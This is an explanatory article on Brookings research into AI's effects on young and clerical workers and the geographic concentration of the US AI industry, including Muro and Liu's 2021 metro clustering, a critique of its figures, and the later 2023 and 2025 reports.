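An occupation-level score also can't predict differences by age, because a new accountant and one with 30 years' experience get the same score. Kinder and colleagues raised the possibility that AI would help senior employees while reducing demand for junior ones, but left it as an open question. They also cited experiments in which the least experienced workers gained the most from AI.

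Whether AI caused the gap is still uncertain. In their summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys. Some of the difference between occupations predates ChatGPT. The evidence for an AI effect is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that the declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

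Other research suggests that AI has not had a large effect on overall employment so far. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed, though it uses a different exposure measure. The review also describes a large Danish study in which AI changed workers' tasks but not their employment, hours or earnings.

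This is consistent with the main 2024 finding, since Kinder and colleagues said that exposure doesn't predict job loss, but it is harder to reconcile with their concern about clerical workers. The payroll study also found that women were more exposed on average, but it relied largely on the same ratings, so this isn't independent confirmation. In a later review for Brookings, a researcher noted that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use of AI, and said it was too early to claim that AI was harming particular groups of workers. Clerical jobs may still prove vulnerable, but the evidence through mid-2026 is much stronger for young workers than for women in office support.

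## Where did she and Muro find the US AI industry, and what did they advise?

Brookings published Muro and Liu's *The geography of AI* in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. State and city leaders were already asking whether they should try to build their own AI industries. Muro and Liu found that the US industry was growing fast but still small, and that much of it was in the San Francisco Bay Area and a few other metros. AI companies' share of new technology firms had risen from less than 1 percent to about 5 percent in a decade, but only 3 percent of all US firms were using AI in 2018.

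### What they counted

Muro and Liu used seven indicators, four for research and three for commercial activity:

| Indicator | Data source |
|---|---|
| Federal AI research grants to universities | STAR METRICS, a federal database |
| Federal AI contracts with private firms | Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI |
| Papers at two leading AI conferences | Conference proceedings |
| AI patents | US Patent and Trademark Office |
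| Companies selling AI products | Crunchbase |
| Job postings that ask for AI skills | Emsi, a labor market data firm |
| Online résumés that list AI skills | Emsi |

They searched grants, patents and job data for keywords such as "neural networks" and "speech recognition". To find AI companies, they went through more than 700 Crunchbase categories and picked 14 by judgement. These included robotics, so a robot maker that used little AI could still count as an AI company.

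Liu and Muro assigned each patent to the location of its owner rather than its inventor, because they wanted to know where it would be available for commercial use. They assigned a company's conference papers to its headquarters, so a paper by Google researchers in New York counts for the Bay Area. This makes headquarters cities look stronger in research than they are.

Liu says she ran the cluster analysis, so the classification of cities is the part of the report most clearly hers. On the Brookings podcast TechTank, she and Muro discussed with host Darrell West why some places do better in AI than others.

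### How the clustering works

Muro and Liu divided each indicator by population and sorted 384 metro areas with k-means, a common form of cluster analysis in which the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. Here are five invented metros with only two measures, both per 100,000 residents:

| Metro | Research papers | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 8 |
| D | 10 | 8 |
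| E | 9 | 2 |

Suppose we want two groups and use A and B as the starting centers. The algorithm assigns each metro to the nearest center, measured as straight-line distance on a graph. C, D and E are all closer to B, so A is alone and the other four form a group. The algorithm then moves each center to the average of its group. The large group's center is now at 7.5 papers and 5 companies, which is 5.4 units from B. A is 2 units from B, so B joins A's group. The centers move again, to (2, 2) and (9, 6). No metro switches groups after that, so the algorithm stops with A and B in one group and C, D and E in the other.

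If the analyst asks for three groups and starts from A, C and E, the groups are A and B, C and D, and E alone. E is a university town with plenty of research and few companies. Whether it appears as a distinct type depends on how many groups the analyst asks for.

Muro and Liu tried every number of groups from three to nine and kept the five they thought were most informative. They report no statistical test for choosing five. Their description of the procedure is also a little inconsistent, since the main text describes one analysis of all seven indicators, while the appendix describes analyzing research and commercial activity separately and reviewing both sets of clusters. They also don't say whether they put the indicators on a common scale first, which matters because k-means otherwise gives more weight to measures with larger numbers. The five groups are a reasonable way to describe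 the country, but other analysts could have drawn different groups from the same data.

### The five groups

| Group | Metros | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area "superstar" | 2 | San Francisco, San Jose |
| Early adopters | 13 | New York, Boston, Seattle, Austin, Lincoln, Santa Fe |
| Federal research and contracting centers | 21 | Pittsburgh, Ann Arbor, Madison, Ithaca |
| Potential adoption centers | 87 | Chicago, Atlanta, Dallas, Houston, Detroit |
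| Others | 261 | No significant AI activity |

The Bay Area had about a quarter of the country's AI conference papers, patents and companies. Per person, it had about four times as many AI companies and job postings as the average early adopter. The research centers were mostly university towns that won federal money and published well but had few AI businesses.

Santa Fe and Lincoln are in the same group as New York because of the per-person measures. A metro of 150,000 people needs only 150 AI job postings to match the rate of a metro of 20 million with 20,000. One employer can change the result in a place that small, and American Express, which was among the top AI employers in both Lincoln and Santa Fe, may have helped put both in the second-highest group through its hiring. Chicago had a lot of AI activity in total but too little per resident, and ended up two groups lower.

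Per-person measures are a fair way to judge how important AI is to a local economy, but they are much less useful for finding places with enough workers and companies to support a large industry.

### How concentrated was it?

Muro and Liu's most widely repeated claim is that the Bay Area and the early adopters, 15 metros in all, had about two-thirds of the nation's AI "assets and capabilities". Their own table for the 87 potential adoption centers makes this hard to accept. Subtracting those centers' share from 100 percent gives the most that the top 15 could have had, even if the remaining 282 metros had nothing:

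| Indicator | Share of the 87 centers | Most the top 15 could have |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research grants | 37% | 63% |
| Job postings | 36% | 64% |
| Job profiles | 34% | 66% |
| Federal contracts | 33% | 67% |
| Patents | 26% | 74% |
| Companies | 26% | 74% |
| Conference papers | 15% | 85% |

The remaining metros also had some AI activity. Muro and Liu attributed about 5 percent of the total to the 261 "others", and they included the 21 research centers because of their federal funding. The two-thirds figure is therefore too high for grants, contracts and both job measures. It could be right for patents and companies only if the research centers had almost none of either.

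Brookings' other accounts of the same data give lower figures. The report's Brookings web page puts the top 15 metros at "over half" on six indicators and leaves out research grants, as does Brookings' *Five charts that reveal the geography of the AI economy*. A month after the report, *How to prevent a winner-take-most outcome for the U.S. AI economy* (Muro and Liu 2021) gave 40 to 50 percent of research and 50 to 60 percent of firms and hiring. "About half" is the better summary, and it is still very concentrated, since the 15 metros had only about a fifth of the country's population in the 2020 census.

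The higher number is the one that spread, and Axios' *A massive regional gap is opening around AI* (2021) repeated it the day the report came out. Axios also wrote that more than half of 261 metros surveyed had no significant AI activity, but the correct figure was 261 of 384.

A separate problem with the job counts is that they come from two sources with very different national totals. The 87 centers had 154,054 AI job postings in 2019, which Muro and Liu give as 36 percent of the national total, implying a total of about 428,000. Elsewhere in the report they put the national total at 163,018, only slightly more than the count for the 87 centers alone. The larger total comes from Emsi and the smaller from Burning Glass, another labor market data firm.

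The two firms evidently defined AI jobs very differently. For the Emsi data, a posting counted if it mentioned even one skill on Muro and Liu's list. All the city figures use Emsi, so the difference doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between cities. But the claim that AI accounted for only 0.7 percent of job postings depends on the narrower count.

### Advice for each type of city

Muro and Liu wanted local leaders to assess their position before deciding whether to pursue AI, and they didn't think every city should pursue it.

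They expected the Bay Area to stay ahead, so they wrote mostly about its responsibilities. They wanted it to set standards for ethical AI, make its workforce more diverse, and encourage its companies to put offices and investment in other regions. Early adopters could "go big" by competing for federal research awards and applying AI to industries where they were already strong. Their most ambitious model was Toronto's Vector Institute, to which Canadian governments and companies had committed $100 million in 2017, partly to stop AI researchers from leaving for the United States.

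The main danger for the research centers was a brain drain, because graduates and professors had good reason to leave places with few AI jobs. Muro and Liu cited evidence that students create fewer startups after AI professors leave. They suggested research partnerships with companies, like the one that brought an NVIDIA supercomputer to the University of Florida.

They advised the 87 potential adoption centers to concentrate on using AI, since inventing it would be too expensive for most of them. Local governments could teach businesses what AI was good for, offer small grants, or become early customers. In Indianapolis, business leaders worried that large employers such as Cummins and Eli Lilly were looking elsewhere for data science talent. Indiana had three major research universities, but little of their AI work was within 50 miles of Indianapolis, so the business leaders planned a hub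 in the city to bring in the universities' researchers. Muro and Liu thought the other 261 metros should mostly help local firms adopt ready-made AI tools.

The advice is sensible, but it follows the group labels too closely. Lincoln and Santa Fe are in the group that could "go big", while Muro and Liu told the group that includes Chicago and Atlanta to be "highly realistic". But Chicago is much better able to support a large AI project than Santa Fe. A mayor would learn more from the city's seven indicators than from its group label.

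### The argument over concentration

In their October 2021 article, Muro and Liu argued that cities couldn't correct the imbalance by themselves. They feared a "winner-take-most" outcome, in which a few places capture most of an industry's activity and gains. An early lead attracts skilled workers and investors, who in turn attract more companies, and the lead grows. They wanted the federal government to act while the industry's geography could still change.

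Economists have long had a good argument for letting industries cluster. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development*, a later commentary, traces it to Alfred Marshall in the 1890s and to Michael Porter of Harvard Business School. When an industry clusters, workers can change employers without moving, specialized suppliers have enough customers, and ideas pass quickly between firms. If AI advances this way, spreading it out could reduce innovation nationally. Others think intervention is unnecessary because new technologies eventually spread anyway.

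Both sides can cite a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who followed 29 new technologies. Related jobs spread to more places over time, but the pioneering places kept an advantage for decades, especially in the best jobs.

In the 2023 report *Building AI cities*, Muro, Liu and colleagues argued that extreme clustering of the AI industry raises housing prices in the leading cities, drains talent from other places, and may narrow the range of technologies that companies develop. As evidence that federal investment can change this pattern, they cited research on the Space Race, which found that public research spending returned more than 20 percent to society and permanently changed where high-tech industry was located.

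This is a good case for public research, but it doesn't settle the argument about clustering. That would require knowing whether the same money would have produced more in the existing hubs, which Muro and his co-authors don't estimate. Their case is stronger if the goal is to give more places a share of the gains than if it is to get the most innovation for the money.

The later Brookings commentary adds that AI developed in a few rich cities may serve people elsewhere poorly. It cites a study in which 71 percent of the patient data used to train diagnostic models came from California, Massachusetts or New York. That is a weakness, but not by itself a reason to move a Bay Area company, which could fix it by collecting data from more states.

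*Building AI cities* also included an early look at generative AI. Six metros (San Francisco, San Jose, New York, Los Angeles, Boston and Seattle) had 47 percent of generative AI job postings over ten months. The dates are unclear, because Muro and colleagues also describe the data as covering only the five months from January to May 2023. They were cautious about such new figures and said open-source models might help the industry spread.

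By then the government had started doing some of what Muro and Liu had asked for. The National Science Foundation had set up 19 AI research institutes with links to 37 states, and a federal competition had given $65 million to a Georgia coalition that was bringing AI into manufacturing. Each institute received about $4 million to $5 million a year, which can pay for a good research program but is unlikely to create a local industry. Muro and colleagues wanted the government to go much further:

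- Congress should raise non-defense AI research funding to $8 billion in fiscal 2024.
- The government should create a shared national resource for computing power and data, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years.
- Congress should fully fund the regional technology programs it had already authorized.

They advised states and cities to build plans around these federal competitions, and thought even a losing bid could be worthwhile if it got local universities and companies to agree on a strategy.

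### The 2025 map

Muro returned to the subject with Shriya Methkupally, without Liu, in Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025). They expanded the seven indicators to 14, covering talent, innovation and business adoption. They sorted 195 larger metros into six groups and treated 192 smaller ones separately:

| Group | Metros |
|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 |
| Star Hubs | 28 |
| Emerging Centers | 14 |
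| Focused Movers | 29 |
| Nascent Adopters | 79 |
| Others | 43 |

The Bay Area was still alone in the top tier, with 13 percent of AI job postings. Chicago joined the second tier, according to Route Fifty's *Usual cities dominate AI readiness, but more are rising* (2025), and so did Dallas, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report*. Both had been potential adoption centers in 2021. They may well have improved, but the method also changed. The 2021 profiles of individual metros used per-person values, while the 2025 profiles use scaled raw values, which favor big cities.

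The 2021 and 2025 reports offer no sign that AI hiring became less concentrated. The 30 leading metros in the 2025 report had 67 percent of AI job postings, while the 36 leading metros in 2021 could have had at most 64 percent. This comparison is rough because the groups and the data differ. The 2021 report also gave 15 metros a share of about two-thirds, but that figure was too high, and the 2025 figure covers only job postings, so the two don't show that AI spread from 15 metros to 30.

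Much of the Star Hubs' share of AI job postings reflects their size, unlike the Bay Area's. The Star Hubs had 46 percent of metro-area employment and 54 percent of AI job postings, according to InnovationMap's *eyes on AI*, so their share of postings was only about 17 percent higher than their share of jobs.

Muro and Methkupally described the spread of AI beyond the main centers as modest, and advised the weakest metros to start with basic AI literacy and practical uses in routine work. A follow-up, Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*, cites an estimate by Bloom and his colleagues that a new technology can take around 50 years to spread fully. This estimate supports Muro and Liu's original worry that waiting would leave many places behind for decades, though it suggests that a few years of federal grants won't much change where AI is concentrated.
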